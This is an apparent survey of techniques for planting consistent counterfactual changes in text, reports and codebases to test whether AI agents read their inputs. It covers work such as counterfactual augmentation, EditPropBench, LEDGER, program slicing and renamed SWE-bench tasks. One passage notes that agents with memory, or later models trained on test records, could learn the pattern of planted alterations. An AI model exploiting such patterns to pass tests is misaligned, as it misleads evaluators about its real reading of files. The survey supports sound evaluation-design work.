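The formal definition of a contrast set doesn't require the altered text to be coherent, although an expert would presumably reject a text that contradicted itself. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) had made coherence an explicit condition in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They paid crowd workers to revise texts so that a different label became correct, for instance by turning a negative film review into a positive one, and instructed them to keep the text coherent and make no unnecessary changes.

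The workers revised 2,440 film reviews. They also revised sentence pairs from a dataset in which the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They changed one sentence in each pair and kept the other. For example, "Students are indoors" became "Students are on the soccer field", while the other sentence still placed the students in a lecture hall. After other workers checked the revisions, there were 9,064 revised pairs.

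Two people who both avoid unnecessary changes can still make different edits. In Kaushik and colleagues' study, two workers revised each review. On average, both workers changed only 25.5% of the places that at least one of them changed. The figure was 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 words or word fragments and 16.2% for the longest. Several consistent edits may be about equally small, so an evaluator can't expect a second person to produce the same altered version.

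The main experiment trained classifiers on original reviews, revised reviews or both. The table gives the percentage of reviews that two of these classifiers labelled correctly: a support vector machine, which is a simple classifier that weighs individual words, and BERT, an early language model already trained on a large body of text.

| Training reviews | Simple classifier, original | Simple classifier, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
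|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 3,400, half of each | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

After training on original reviews alone, the simple classifier did no better than guessing on the revised ones. It had given weight to words such as "horror" and "romantic", which happen to go with bad and good reviews. The workers left those words alone because they don't express an opinion. In the combined data, the same words appear under both labels, so they are no longer useful clues. The last row shows that the improvement on revised reviews didn't come just from having twice as much data. Combined training did lower accuracy on the original reviews by a point or two.

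### The same edit made too often

The benefit depends on the variety of the edits. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, argued that crowd workers rely on a few simple patterns and leave other relevant features untouched. Suppose a worker changes "the two children are eating" to "the two children are drinking" to create a contradiction. A classifier trained on many such pairs learns to compare verbs. It may then miss the contradiction when someone changes "two children" to "three children", because the number stayed the same in every training pair.

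The researchers sorted the revised sentence pairs by type of edit. The most common type, replacing a short phrase, had 2,760 examples, while changes to a quantity had 344 and changes to a negation had only 200. They then trained a model on one type of edit and tested it on others. A model trained on insertions scored 79.3% on new insertions, but 67.8% on single-word replacements and 55.0% on negations. A model trained on the same number of ordinary examples did better on both of the other types, scoring 75.2% on single-word replacements and 69.3% on negations.

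Joshi and He also derived this effect in a simplified linear model. They divided the features that actually determine the label into those the edits change and those they don't. If the edited features account for less than (1 + √13)/6, or about 0.77, of the total strength of these features, training on the edits produces a larger error than training without them. This threshold depends on the model's assumptions, such as that misleading features are as strong as the relevant ones.

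Repeated edits can also create new misleading clues. In the sentence-pair data, words such as "not" already tended to appear in contradictions, and the revisions strengthened that tendency. On a test in which "not" appeared without a contradiction, models trained on revised data scored 49.6%, compared with 57.5% for models trained on ordinary data.

An evaluator who always lowers the first sales figure by a quarter will learn only whether agents notice that kind of change. An agent could pass every such test and still copy old customer names and dates. The altered files would also share a pattern. An agent that saw only one of them and kept no memory couldn't learn the pattern, but an agent that stored earlier tasks might, and so might a later model trained on records of the tests.

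Kaushik and colleagues' data give some reason to take this seriously. BERT learned to distinguish original reviews from revised ones with 77.3% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. But on the sentence pairs, its accuracy stayed within about three points of the 66.7% it would have got by always choosing the more common class. Those classifiers saw many labelled examples of both kinds, which a working agent normally wouldn't. Still, an evaluator planning a series of tests should vary the type of fact, the direction of the change and the wording of the repairs.

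### Rewriting the end of a story

Labels give a revision a simple target, but they don't show how one changed event affects later ones. Qin, Bosselut and colleagues (2019) created the TimeTravel dataset to study this in *Counterfactual Story Reasoning and Generation*. Each story has five sentences. The first sets the scene and stays fixed, a new event contradicts the second, and a writer changes the last three as little as possible to make the story make sense again. For example, if Pierre dresses for Halloween as a werewolf instead of a vampire, a brown sweater fits his costume better than a black cape.

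TimeTravel contains 29,849 human rewritings. In the original version of one story, Alec buys lettered blocks for his daughter, who makes words with them. In the altered version, he can't afford any. The writer had Alec make the blocks himself, so the rest of the ending could stay almost the same. This edit changes few words, but it adds the fact that Alec made the blocks, which might conflict with something else in a longer document, much like the lowered sales target.

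The language models of 2019 often kept the old plot and ignored the new event. In one story, Rob trips over another player during a soccer match, apologises and plays the best game of his life. In the new event, he learns the guitar instead. A version of OpenAI's GPT-2 trained on human rewritings wrote that Rob tripped over the guitar during the song, apologised and played the best song of his life.

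Human raters scored the endings from 1 to 3. That model's endings averaged 2.62 for keeping to the original plot, slightly above the 2.55 for human endings, but only 1.82 for respecting the new event, compared with 2.52 for human endings. BLEU is a standard score that counts the word sequences a text shares with human-written versions. It correlated strongly with the plot ratings (0.68) but slightly negatively with the ratings for the new event (−0.18), so a measure of word overlap can score an ending higher for leaving contradictions in place.

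*Unsupervised Editing for Counterfactual Stories* introduces EDUCAT, a method that tries to find the conflicting words before changing anything. For each word in the old ending, it uses GPT-2 to calculate the following ratio.

P(word | original event) / P(word | new event)

Both probabilities also depend on the opening sentence and the preceding words of the ending. If Kelly finally beats a video game, "happy" is a likely word in the ending. If she never beats it, "happy" becomes less likely, the ratio rises, and the word becomes a candidate for editing. EDUCAT then proposes replacing, deleting or inserting a word, and accepts or rejects the edit based on how fluent the result is and how well it fits the new event. It repeats this for 100 steps.

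Such a method might miss dependents that sound natural but are false. For example, a total of 250 may look as likely after a regional figure of 90 as after one of 120, unless the model adds up the figures.

The paper measures how well an ending balances coherence with few edits by taking the harmonic mean of two scores, EntScore and BLEU. EntScore is a classifier's estimate of how well the ending follows from the new event. A high BLEU score usually means few edits here, because the human-written endings keep much of the original wording. The harmonic mean, 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*), is low if either score is low.

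| Source of the ending | BLEU | EntScore | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with no special training | 1.39 | 54.21 | 2.71 |
| GPT-2 trained to reproduce old endings | 76.37 | 18.00 | 29.13 |
| EDUCAT | 44.05 | 32.28 | 37.26 |
| GPT-2 trained on human rewritings | 76.35 | 35.06 | 48.05 |
| People | 64.76 | 80.56 | 71.80 |

Untrained GPT-2 fitted the new event fairly well but wrote almost entirely new endings, while the model trained to reproduce old endings changed little and fitted the new event poorly. EDUCAT had the best balance among methods that didn't learn from human rewritings. People did well on both scores, which suggests that the conflict between them comes mostly from the systems' limits and not from the task. EntScore may favour people somewhat, because it was trained on human rewritings from the same dataset. But human raters also found the human ending more coherent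 than EDUCAT's in 64% of comparisons and less coherent in 12%.

### Validity and minimality in recent work

Newer work still finds that models struggle to make an edit both effective and small. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) asked language models to revise an input so that their own answer would change, and counted a revision as valid if the answer changed. On a dataset about income, average validity was 97.14% when the models could edit freely and 36.30% when they had to make the smallest possible edit. Valid edits were smaller under that requirement, but across all models and datasets they matched the smallest valid edit only 14.9% of the time. Neither more capable models nor longer reasoning clearly helped.

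In CoBe's rewriting tasks, models more often changed too much than too little. Asking for the smallest possible edit may lead them to change too little instead. This is only a guess, because the two studies set different tasks, but an evaluator who asks a model for a minimal edit should check that it has made all the necessary repairs.

*DTO* (Girard and Piccardi, 2026) addresses the copying problem in TimeTravel. The ending usually needs few changes, and only in small parts. Standard training rewards a model for reproducing the human rewrite word by word, and since much of the rewrite matches the original ending, the model can do well by copying. *DTO* proposes an alternative that starts from a difference between two similarities.

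Δ = M(output, human rewriting) − M(output, original ending)

M can be any measure of similarity. Suppose M runs from 0 to 1 and the human rewriting has a similarity of 0.8 to the original ending. A model that copies the original gets a high 0.8 on the ordinary measure, but its Δ is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. A model that reproduces the human rewriting gets a Δ of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. An ending unlike either text could have a Δ near zero, so Girard and Piccardi report a second score that adds the ordinary similarity to Δ.

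They trained a model directly on such scores, using a version of M that lets the training process calculate how to improve each output. They report that their method beat standard training and a method based on ranked examples, and was competitive with two current large language models. Their method needs human rewritings to learn from, which an evaluator editing a company's files is unlikely to have. But Δ could help grade the agent by comparing its summary with those expected for the altered and original versions.

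Wang and colleagues' iFlip revises a text repeatedly. One model proposes an edit that should change a classifier's label. If the label doesn't change, the model receives feedback, such as the classifier's confidence or a written critique, and tries again. Compared with three earlier methods, iFlip raised validity by 78.8% on average, but similarity in meaning to the original text fell by 4.95%.

Those averages combine tasks with very different results. With Llama 3.3 70B as the editor and all the feedback combined, iFlip changed the label of every film review, with an average similarity of 0.896 to the originals. Asking the same model for a minimal edit did worse on both measures, changing 92.4% of labels with a similarity of 0.868. On news articles, iFlip raised the success rate from 41.6% to 97.5%, but similarity fell from 0.707 to 0.460, presumably because moving an article from sports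 to business means replacing most of what it is about.

One failure Wang and colleagues describe in the earlier methods is changing some mentions of a person or organisation but not others. iFlip's repeated attempts often fixed this. In a small study with three participants and ten articles, its edits averaged 5.13 out of 6 for overall satisfaction, against 2.67 and 2.93 for two earlier methods.

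In iFlip, however, an edit succeeds if it changes a classifier's label, even if the edited text contradicts itself. For a planted change, the check in the loop would have to look for leftover contradictions instead. Wang and colleagues also found it important to stop as soon as an edit succeeded, because further revision sometimes undid the success.

An evaluator could make every repair the fact graph calls for, then try undoing the edits one at a time. If the file stays consistent without an edit, the evaluator can restore the original wording, for example by changing "one of the larger regions" back to "largest region". Edits that depend on each other, such as a new total and a share calculated from it, have to be tested together. This won't always find the smallest consistent edit, but it removes unnecessary changes.

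## Carrying a change through a document

An evaluator can find every dependent in the short sales report by reading it. In a 60-page report, the same sales figure might appear in a summary, a chart caption and an appendix, and other sentences might describe it without giving the number. Finding all of these by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it with programs and language models. The simplest method replaces every mention of a value, while more complete methods record which passages depend on which facts.

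### Replacing every mention

Entity substitution replaces a name, date or number with another throughout a text. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, used it to study whether models answer questions from a passage or from memory. Given a question, a passage and the answer, their program replaces the answer throughout the passage, usually with something of the same type, and treats the replacement as the new right answer. In one edited passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan instead of Germany in April 1917. When asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany.

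The method works without understanding the text, so it misses anything that depends on the answer without naming it. For example, it would have left any later mention of Berlin or the Kaiser unchanged. Replacing every match can also change too much. For a question about the country of Jordan, the program changed the Jordan River to "the His Airness River", using a nickname of the basketball player Michael Jordan.

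The researchers graded 80 to 100 examples of each kind of substitution. Replacements taken from other answers of the same type in the dataset were grammatical in 84% of passages, compared with 98% for the originals. The graders' own answers matched the intended one 82% of the time with these replacements, compared with 91% for the originals.

*Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) used the same method to make 99,094 examples for training models to follow a supplied text. The program picks each replacement from a bank of 76,953 names, dates and numbers, and rejects it if it already appears in the passage. This check is useful for a planted change too, because if the new value also appears elsewhere in the file, an agent that reports it may have read a different line.

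An automatic audit of 200 examples found the new name in every passage and the old name in none, but it didn't check for contradictions. In one passage, David Soul is born in "Amritsar, Illinois", and the Chicago White Sox have become the Amritsar White Sox. Another example gives Sri Lanka as the new answer, but the altered text printed beside it still calls the rufiyaa the currency of the Maldives. This may only be a slip in the paper. The audit couldn't have caught it, because it sampled from only one of the two source datasets and this example came from the other.

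The program doesn't update pronouns, so a woman who replaces a man may still be called "he" in the next sentence. Ju and colleagues acknowledge this problem and the implausible places. They didn't test any models on the dataset.

### Why well-known facts are poor candidates

Longpre and colleagues measured how often a model kept its old answer after the passage changed. They calculated a memorisation ratio using only questions the model had answered correctly from the original passage.

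M = *p*ₒ / (*p*ₒ + *p*ₛ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of altered passages for which the model gave the original answer, and *p*ₛ is the share for which it gave the substitute. The ratio excludes any other answer.

Models trained on Natural Questions, a dataset of general questions, gave the original answer up to 20% of the time. For models trained on questions about news articles, the figure reached 75%. This ratio depended heavily on whether the model had seen the answer before. For one model trained on Natural Questions, it was 29.5% on training questions, 27.1% on new questions whose answers appeared in the training data, and 1.5% on new questions with unfamiliar answers. On questions with familiar answers, the ratio also rose with model size, from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion.

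These models are now very old. *ReverseMath* reports much lower rates, which suggests that current models may follow the text more often, although its maths problems are a different task. Even a low rate is a problem for a planted change, because if an agent reports Germany, the evaluator can't tell whether it skipped the file or read it but answered from memory. This is another reason to change a private fact, which the model is unlikely to have learned in training.

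Leftover contradictions create a similar ambiguity. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense, 2024) describes entity substitution as the most popular way to make a passage conflict with a model's knowledge. It cites one study in which substitution damaged the passage's grammar, and another in which models accepted more coherent passages more readily. An agent might therefore read a planted value but reject it because of a leftover contradiction, as it might with the physiotherapy in the surgeon's record.

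### How EditPropBench tests propagation

EditPropBench measures how well language models revise the sentences that entity substitution misses. It is a set of artificial research papers, and the "medium-scale" example came from it. Kruthof built it in three stages.

1. A program starts from a fact graph and writes a paper in rigid template sentences, recording which facts each sentence depends on.
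2. A language model, gpt-5-mini, rewrites each sentence in more natural prose, and a check confirms that the required values are still there.
3. The program pairs the paper with an instruction to change one fact. The graph determines which sentences have to change and which should stay.

The benchmark has 122 editing tasks based on 89 papers, with 1,907 dependent sentences of four types. The examples in the table come from the task that changes the number of documents from 215 to 80, except for "of intermediate scope", which comes from the benchmark's definitions.

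| Type of dependent sentence | Example | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| States the number | "across 215 paper-like documents" | 1,239 |
| Uses the standard label | "medium-scale" | 226 |
| Uses a paraphrase from a short fixed list | "of intermediate scope" | 168 |
| Uses a free paraphrase | "neither tiny nor sprawling" | 274 |

Three scores measure the revised paper.

- Local Edit Success is the share of sentences directly stating the edited fact that now have the new value.
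- Edit-Ripple Adherence is the share of dependent sentences that the model revised correctly.
- Collateral Damage Rate is the share of unrelated sentences that the model damaged.

An editor that rewrote everything might score well on the first two measures and badly on the third. The main results use only Edit-Ripple Adherence, so they don't measure how much damage the models did elsewhere.

### What the models missed

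The hardest cases are the 442 sentences with paraphrases and 19 similar ones marked for deletion. Five models that rewrote the whole paper in one go correctly revised between 14.8% and 70.5% of these 461. Find-and-replace scored zero by design, because none of these sentences contains a value it could match.

Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score. It replaced "intermediate coverage of the model space" with "narrow coverage" when the number of models in a study fell from six to four. But when the size of a dataset rose from 90 to 195, it left "a focused handful of items" in place. Most of its failures were sentences it copied unchanged. An evaluator who compares the two versions will miss these failures, because a comparison shows only the sentences that changed.

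A second test mixed all four types of sentence and gave the paraphrases new wording. Find-and-replace did well because most of the dependent sentences stated the number or used its standard label.

| Editor | Method | Dependents revised |
|---|---|---|
| Find-and-replace | Replaces matching values | 75.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Returns only the changed sentences | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | Plans, then rewrites the paper | 82.7% |
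| Llama-3.3-70B | Rewrites the paper | 86.7% |
| gpt-5-mini | Rewrites the paper | 90.4% |

The table shows that a high overall score can hide poor performance on paraphrases. An evaluator who used find-and-replace would fix three-quarters of the dependents and could easily think the job was done. The table doesn't show which model is best, because the models used different methods.

### Planning made the results worse

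In Kruthof's test, having Claude Opus 4.7 list the sentences it needed to change before changing them lowered its score on the hard cases from 70.5% to 55.5%. The model correctly revised 192 of the free paraphrases without a plan. With a plan, it got 74 of those wrong and fixed only 23 that it had previously missed. Planning made almost no difference to sentences that stated the number. gpt-5-mini showed the same pattern, with smaller losses.

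Kruthof offers three possible explanations: the plan may leave out some dependents, the model may edit too cautiously once it has a plan, or the longer input may be harder to handle. The experiment can't distinguish between them. If the first is right, a plan does harm when the editor treats it as a complete list, and an evaluator can avoid this by rereading the whole document while editing.

### How far to trust the scores

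Because a program wrote the papers from a graph, Kruthof knows every dependent the graph contains, which would be almost impossible for a real paper. However, some of the resulting prose is strange. Few human authors would describe 90 items as "a focused handful", so a model that leaves this phrase unchanged after the number rises to 195 keeps a description that was already odd. The four types also cover only repeated numbers and descriptive wording, so they don't test whether a model recalculates a total or detects that a bonus no longer makes sense.

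Kruthof's audit of real papers found such wording outside the benchmark, but it didn't test any models on editing those papers, so how well models edit real papers remains unknown.

The scoring depends heavily on another language model. A simple matching program first looks for the new value or a known synonym. If it finds neither, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judges whether the sentence now expresses the new fact. Of the 325 hard cases that Claude Opus 4.7 got right, the program matched 30 and the judge accepted the other 295. The judge comes from the same company as the winning model, which is a reason for caution. However, a judge based on Llama ranked the models it rescored in the same order.

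Kruthof also compared the judge with two human raters, himself and an outside volunteer, on 64 items. The judge and the volunteer agreed closely on whether a hard sentence had changed correctly (kappa 0.871, 30 sentences). The two human raters agreed no more than chance on whether a sentence *should* have changed (kappa −0.06 on the hard sentences). Kappa can be this low when nearly all the answers are the same, so the raters may not have disagreed much. Still, the pilot doesn't confirm that readers would pick out the same dependents as the fact graph.

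The scoring was slightly harsh because it gave Claude Opus 4.7 no credit for correctly removing 17 sentences that were marked for deletion. Counting them would raise its score to about 74%.

### Finding dependents with a graph

A change is harder to carry through a long document because the editor has to notice connections between distant pages. *LEDGER* (Wang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that maps these connections before editing. The system divides a document into parts, such as paragraphs, figures and tables, and records four types of link.

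- **Reference:** one part names another, as in "see Figure 2".
- **Dependency:** a reader can't make sense of one part without another, such as a definition.
- **Containment:** a section contains a paragraph.
- **Relation:** two parts have similar meanings, with a cosine similarity above 0.7.

Program code finds the containment links and calculates the similarities, and a language model identifies the references and dependencies. When a user asks for an edit, LEDGER finds the part to change and collects the parts linked to it in either direction. It then ranks them, with references first and relations last, and gives the model as many as fit within a limit, usually about 1,500 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). After the edit, it checks whether references still point to existing parts, whether important terms have changed and whether related parts have become less similar in meaning.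 Finally, it updates the graph.

Wang and colleagues tested LEDGER with six language models on a benchmark of 1,900 editing tasks. Average consistency was 76.5%, compared with 56.6% when the models received the whole document without a graph. The share of edits that met every criterion rose from 41% to 78%. The comparison method may have been easier to beat because the models changed only the targeted section. LEDGER's consistency was lowest, at 54%, when it had to move or renumber sections.

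The team also removed parts of the system one at a time. Without dependency tracking, consistency fell from 76.2% to 62.5%. Giving the model the whole document instead of the selected parts lowered it to 68.3%, and skipping the check after the edit lowered it to 71.1%.

However, these consistency scores come from programs that check references, terms and section numbers. If North's sales fell to 90 and the report still called them "almost half" of the total, it could pass all of these checks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their measures may miss subtle conflicts in meaning.

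LEDGER's dependency links also differ from the arrows in a fact graph, because they depend on a language model's judgement of whether a passage would be incomplete or unclear without another one. "North was the largest region" is clear without the sales table, so this test might not connect them, even though the table determines whether the sentence is true. The system usually looks for dependencies among only 5 to 10 nearby parts, and it collects only the direct neighbours of the part it edits. An evaluator could adapt it by asking whether a change to one passage could make another false, also comparing distant passages, and following each chain of links to its end.

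### Linking phrases to the data

If the writer links phrases to the data from the start, a program can make many of the repairs. Chen and Xia (2022) designed *CrossData*, a writing tool based on this idea, after interviewing eight professionals who write reports from data. All eight said they reread their documents and corrected them by hand whenever the data changed. One worked at a company with a review team that looked for inconsistencies.

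As the writer types, CrossData recognises phrases that come straight from a table, such as a person's name or score, and phrases that result from a calculation, such as an average, a difference or the name of the person with the lowest score. To work out which calculation a phrase describes, the program analyses the sentence's grammar and looks for words such as "max" or "increased". The writer chooses from a list of suggestions, and the program saves the link between the phrase and the data.

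In one example, Tom has the lowest score, 2.5. When the user changes it to 5.0 in the table, CrossData updates Tom's score in the text and replaces his name with Bob's in the sentence about the lowest score. Find-and-replace would have missed the second change because that sentence doesn't contain Tom's score. Another sentence says that Jacob's score increased. When a change to the table makes this false, CrossData underlines "increase" in red and leaves the user to rewrite the sentence.

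In a test on 206 sentences, Chen and Xia found that the program built 88.8% of 529 links correctly and got about 59 wrong. A wrong link could put a wrong number into the altered version without warning, so the evaluator has to check the links first. Eight experts who tried the tool found that it reduced manual work, but they tested it on ordinary writing, not planted changes.

In the sales report, these links would update the total and North's share, and would show that North is still the largest region. They wouldn't explain what happened to the bonus, because the reason for it isn't calculated from the table. An evaluator who starts with a finished document also has to add the links. This may be worth the effort if the document will be used in many tests, since the evaluator can then try different values with little work.

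An evaluator who writes the whole document from scratch can generate both versions from one list of facts, as Kruthof's program does with its templates, so that the calculations agree within each version. But if a language model then polishes the two versions separately, it will probably introduce differences in wording unrelated to the planted change. It is safer to polish one version and make the other from it by changing only the planted input and its dependents.

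### A procedure for documents

The following steps combine these methods, with the sales report as an example.

1. List the facts. Write down the figures, names, dates and rules in the document, along with every name it uses for each. The list for the sales report includes the bonus target as well as the sales figures.

2. Map the dependents. Take each fact that might be suitable for the test and go through the document sentence by sentence, asking whether a different value could make the sentence false or unsuitable. Include charts, captions and attached files. Then do the same for each dependent that would change, until there are no more.

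3. Choose the change. A private fact with few dependents is usually best. The new value should alter the correct output and shouldn't already appear in the document. Changing North's sales to 80 would be a poor choice, because an agent that reported 80 might have copied South's figure. Record the facts that will stay fixed, such as the January customers.

4. Recompute the numbers. Start from the underlying figures and use the document's own rounding.

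5. Rewrite the sentences that no longer hold. Keep the original wording where it is still true, and match the style of the surrounding text. Read the sentences that aren't on the map as well, since the map may be incomplete.

6. Search for the old value and its paraphrases. For the sales report, this means searching for "120" and "a hundred and twenty", for the old results "250" and "48%", and for phrases such as "almost half" and "nearly half". Check each match before changing it, because 120 might also be the number of employees.

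7. Have a fresh reader check the altered version. The reader should not have seen the original version or the map, and should list anything that seems inconsistent. A second reader can do the same with the original version, to show which problems were already there.

None of these studies tests the whole procedure, and the evidence for the individual steps is uneven. Rewriting is the best-tested step, and EditPropBench shows that even the strongest model misses many paraphrases. LEDGER's results support mapping the dependents first, although its scores mostly concern references and terminology. Kruthof's planning experiment suggests that a model's quick list is not a reliable guide to what to edit. CrossData's test covers automatic recalculation, but only for phrases linked to a table.

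The advice to choose a private fact is based on Longpre and colleagues' results with old models. Searching for exact values had a 75% success rate on EditPropBench's mixed set, but searching for paraphrases has no comparable test. The closest evidence for the final check is that LEDGER lost five points of consistency without its automatic check, which involved no human reader. Kruthof calls systems that check a draft and then revise it an obvious next thing to try on EditPropBench.

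## Carrying a change through a codebase

Unlike prose, code is run by a computer, so if a program calculates one value from another, changing the input changes the result with no further editing. But a codebase also includes tests, settings, comments, documentation and a record of past edits, and these often contain their own copies of a fact.

### One timeout and what depends on it

Suppose a small Python program fetches web pages, and an evaluator changes its default timeout, the longest it waits for a reply, from 30 seconds to 45.

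```python
DEFAULT_TIMEOUT = 30  # half a minute is plenty
ATTEMPTS = 3
RETRY_BUDGET = ATTEMPTS * DEFAULT_TIMEOUT

def fetch(url, timeout=DEFAULT_TIMEOUT):
    ...

if RETRY_BUDGET > settings["job_deadline"]:
    warn("Retries may outlast the job")
```

The retry budget is the longest time that three attempts can take. A separate settings file gives each job a deadline of 120 seconds. The table shows what happens if the evaluator changes only the number in the first line.

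| Dependent | Original version | After the change | What would catch a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of the default | Checks for 30 | Fails | The test suite |
| Retry budget | 90 | 135, automatically | Nothing to fix |
| Job deadline | 120, above the budget | 120, below the budget | A warning when the program runs |
| Comment | "half a minute" | Wrong | A reader |
| Error message | "No reply within 30 seconds" | Wrong | A reader |
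| README, the project's introductory page | "Requests time out after 30 seconds" | Wrong | A reader |
| Stored log of failed requests | Each stopped at 30.0 seconds | Open | A reader |
| Changelog, the list of changes in each release | "2.1: default timeout raised from 10 to 30" | Open | A reader |
| Commit history, the record of every saved edit | Contains the same change | Open | A reader |

Before code runs, a compiler or type checker checks that names exist and that values are of the right kind. It would report an error if the evaluator renamed `fetch` without updating its callers, or set the timeout to a word, but it would accept either 30 or 45. Hsu, Chi and Everett (2026) make this point about software updates in general in *EA-Graph*. A deleted file or a broken import can stop the build, while a changed value can make other code wrong without causing an error.

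The test suite catches one problem here, and only because one test hardcodes 30. Once the evaluator changes that number to 45, every test passes, but the comment, the error message and the README are still wrong. A test that compared the default in `fetch` with `DEFAULT_TIMEOUT` would have passed for any value. Tests of network code also often use a fake server that replies immediately, so no request times out.

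The program now prints a timeout warning, which draws attention to the planted change, even though the deadline is not wrong. Raising the deadline would remove the warning but add a second changed fact. A new default of 40 would avoid the problem, because 3 × 40 is 120, which doesn't exceed the deadline.

What the log, the changelog and the commit history should show depends on when the evaluator wants the default to have become 45. If it has been 45 since version 2.1, the changelog entry should read "from 10 to 45" and the failed requests in the log should have stopped at 45.0 seconds. If someone raised it from 30 to 45 last week, the old entries can stay and the changelog needs a new one. The recent change takes fewer edits, but the new changelog entry would include the new value, so an agent could report 45 without opening the code.

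### Program slicing

Software engineers were studying how to find dependents automatically long before language models. *Program Slicing* (Weiser, 1984) describes a method that breaks a program into parts by analysing its data flow (which values feed into which others) and its control flow (which conditions decide what runs). A slice in Weiser's sense contains every statement that might affect a chosen variable at a chosen point. A forward slice contains everything that a chosen statement might affect, so it is the kind an evaluator needs.

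The usual way to compute a forward slice is with a graph, much like a fact graph.

1. Make a node for each statement and each condition.
2. Draw a data arrow from a statement that sets a variable to every statement that may use that value before something overwrites it.
3. Draw a control arrow from each condition to the statements that run only if it holds.
4. Start at the changed line, follow the arrows as far as they go and collect every node on the way.

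Data arrows lead from `DEFAULT_TIMEOUT` to the retry budget, the default in `fetch` and the condition about the deadline. A control arrow leads from that condition to the warning, which contains no number. `ATTEMPTS` is outside the slice because it doesn't depend on the timeout.

Weiser's own algorithm uses repeated data-flow analysis, rather than this graph, to work out sets of relevant variables and statements. In *SymPas*, Zhang (2019) calls the graph method the current mainstream, but notes that graphs covering many functions take a lot of effort to build and can become extremely large.

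After a planted change, most of the slice will update itself when the program runs, as the retry budget does. The dependents that need editing by hand are mostly outside the slice: the README, the comment, and any place where a programmer typed 30 or 90 instead of referring to the constant. The slice is still useful because it shows where behaviour may change, including at thresholds the new value might cross, such as the deadline.

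### Predicting what a change will affect

Change-impact analysis is the process of working out what a proposed change to software could affect. Slicing is one way to do this. *A Learning Algorithm for Change Impact Prediction* (2015) scores a prediction by comparing the parts predicted to be affected (the candidate set C) with the parts the change actually affects (the actual set A).

Precision = |A ∩ C| / |C|

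Recall = |A ∩ C| / |A|

Precision is the share of flagged parts that the change affects, and recall is the share of affected parts that the method flags.

Static analysis, which examines code without running it, tends to have low precision because it has to allow for every path the program might take. *Interprocedural Slicing Using Dependence Graphs* (1990) describes slices as a way to compute a "safe approximation" of how a modified program's behaviour differs from the original's. A safe approximation includes everything that might change, so it can include false alarms. A cruder method that flags every caller of `fetch` would include a health check that always passes its own timeout of 5 seconds. File-level analysis is cruder still. In Hsu and colleagues' test programs, it flagged about 88 of 96 behaviours when a change affected only about 17, so its precision was at most 19%.

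Running the tests has the opposite weakness. *Watch out for This Commit!* (2016) explains that methods based on test runs cover only the statements that the tests execute. In the original version, the budget of 90 never exceeds the deadline, so the warning never runs. A tool that recorded only those runs would miss the warning's dependence on the timeout.

The same paper describes another approach, which searches past revisions for files that people often changed together. This can find the README, which slicing and tests both miss. It will find the link if earlier commits changed the timeout and the README together, but not if programmers usually forgot to update the README.

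People miss dependents too. *Leveraging Historical Associations between Requirements and Source Code to Identify Impacted Classes* (2018) describes a study by Lindvall and Sandahl in which developers predicted which classes (units of C++ code) would change in a coming release. Nearly all the classes they named did change (average precision 0.96), but they missed about a quarter of those that changed (recall 0.76), even though the projects were fairly small.

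Recent tests of language models use a similar answer key. *Time-Consistent Evaluation of Hierarchical Code Graphs for SWE Agents* (2026) freezes two projects, DragonFly and React, at a cutoff date. For each project, it takes 50 later pull requests, which are sets of edits that developers proposed and merged, and uses the files they modified as the correct answers. This works for testing predictions of which files developers will modify. But an evaluator needs to find the files that developers forgot to update, such as a README, and this key counts them as unaffected.

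Hsu and colleagues avoid this by generating the code themselves, so they know every dependency. Each model had to decide which of 96 previously checked behaviours it could no longer be sure of after an update. Without notes from the earlier check, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a median F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.286, while Claude Sonnet 5 had 1.000. With a record containing a digital fingerprint of each value behind the earlier check, Haiku's median rose to 1.000. The test used only seven generated programs, with one run per condition on each, and their code was unusually tidy, so real projects would probably be harder.

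The wording of the question also mattered. Hsu and colleagues first asked which behaviours were affected by "something they depend on". Some sessions then flagged everything that used a changed file. After the team told the models to consider only the specific values and logic that each behaviour uses, the median for sessions with the fingerprint record rose from 0.67 to 1.000. An evaluator who asks a model to list dependents should be equally specific.

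After finding the dependents, the evaluator still needs to work out what the altered program will do. *CTE-Bench* (Zhang, 2026) gave models the code of a running service, its earlier responses and a change to its code or stored data, then asked them to predict the service's next 40 responses. Four models scored between 54.3% and 61.7%, even when they could see the correct responses up to each point. Where the altered program can run, the evaluator should run it to get the expected output.

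### How rewritten benchmarks stay consistent

Several projects rewrite codebases to find out whether agents solve problems or remember the solutions. Most start from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from public Python repositories, each with tests that a correct fix must pass.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang et al., 2026) changes the names an agent sees in a project without editing the project's files. A program builds a dictionary of replacements for parts of names, so "Query" becomes "Ledger" wherever it appears, and `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`. A translator converts everything the agent reads and converts its commands back before they run. Names that belong to Python or to outside libraries stay the same.

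They also reword the bug report, reorder functions within files and rewrite the code near the bug. They keep a reordered or rewritten version of the code only if the tests that passed before still pass and the tests for the bug still fail. Human reviewers checked 100 samples of each type of change and confirmed that the task was the same.

Together, the changes lowered the share of bugs fixed in a single attempt by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points across four models. Renaming had the largest effect of any single change. This suggests that the models relied partly on familiar names, but `LedgerSuite` is also a poor name for a set of queries and could confuse an agent that had never seen the project. To test this, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 tasks that were newer than the model. It solved 17.27% both with and without the rewriting. That is only 19 tasks, so the test could easily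 have missed a moderate effect on difficulty.

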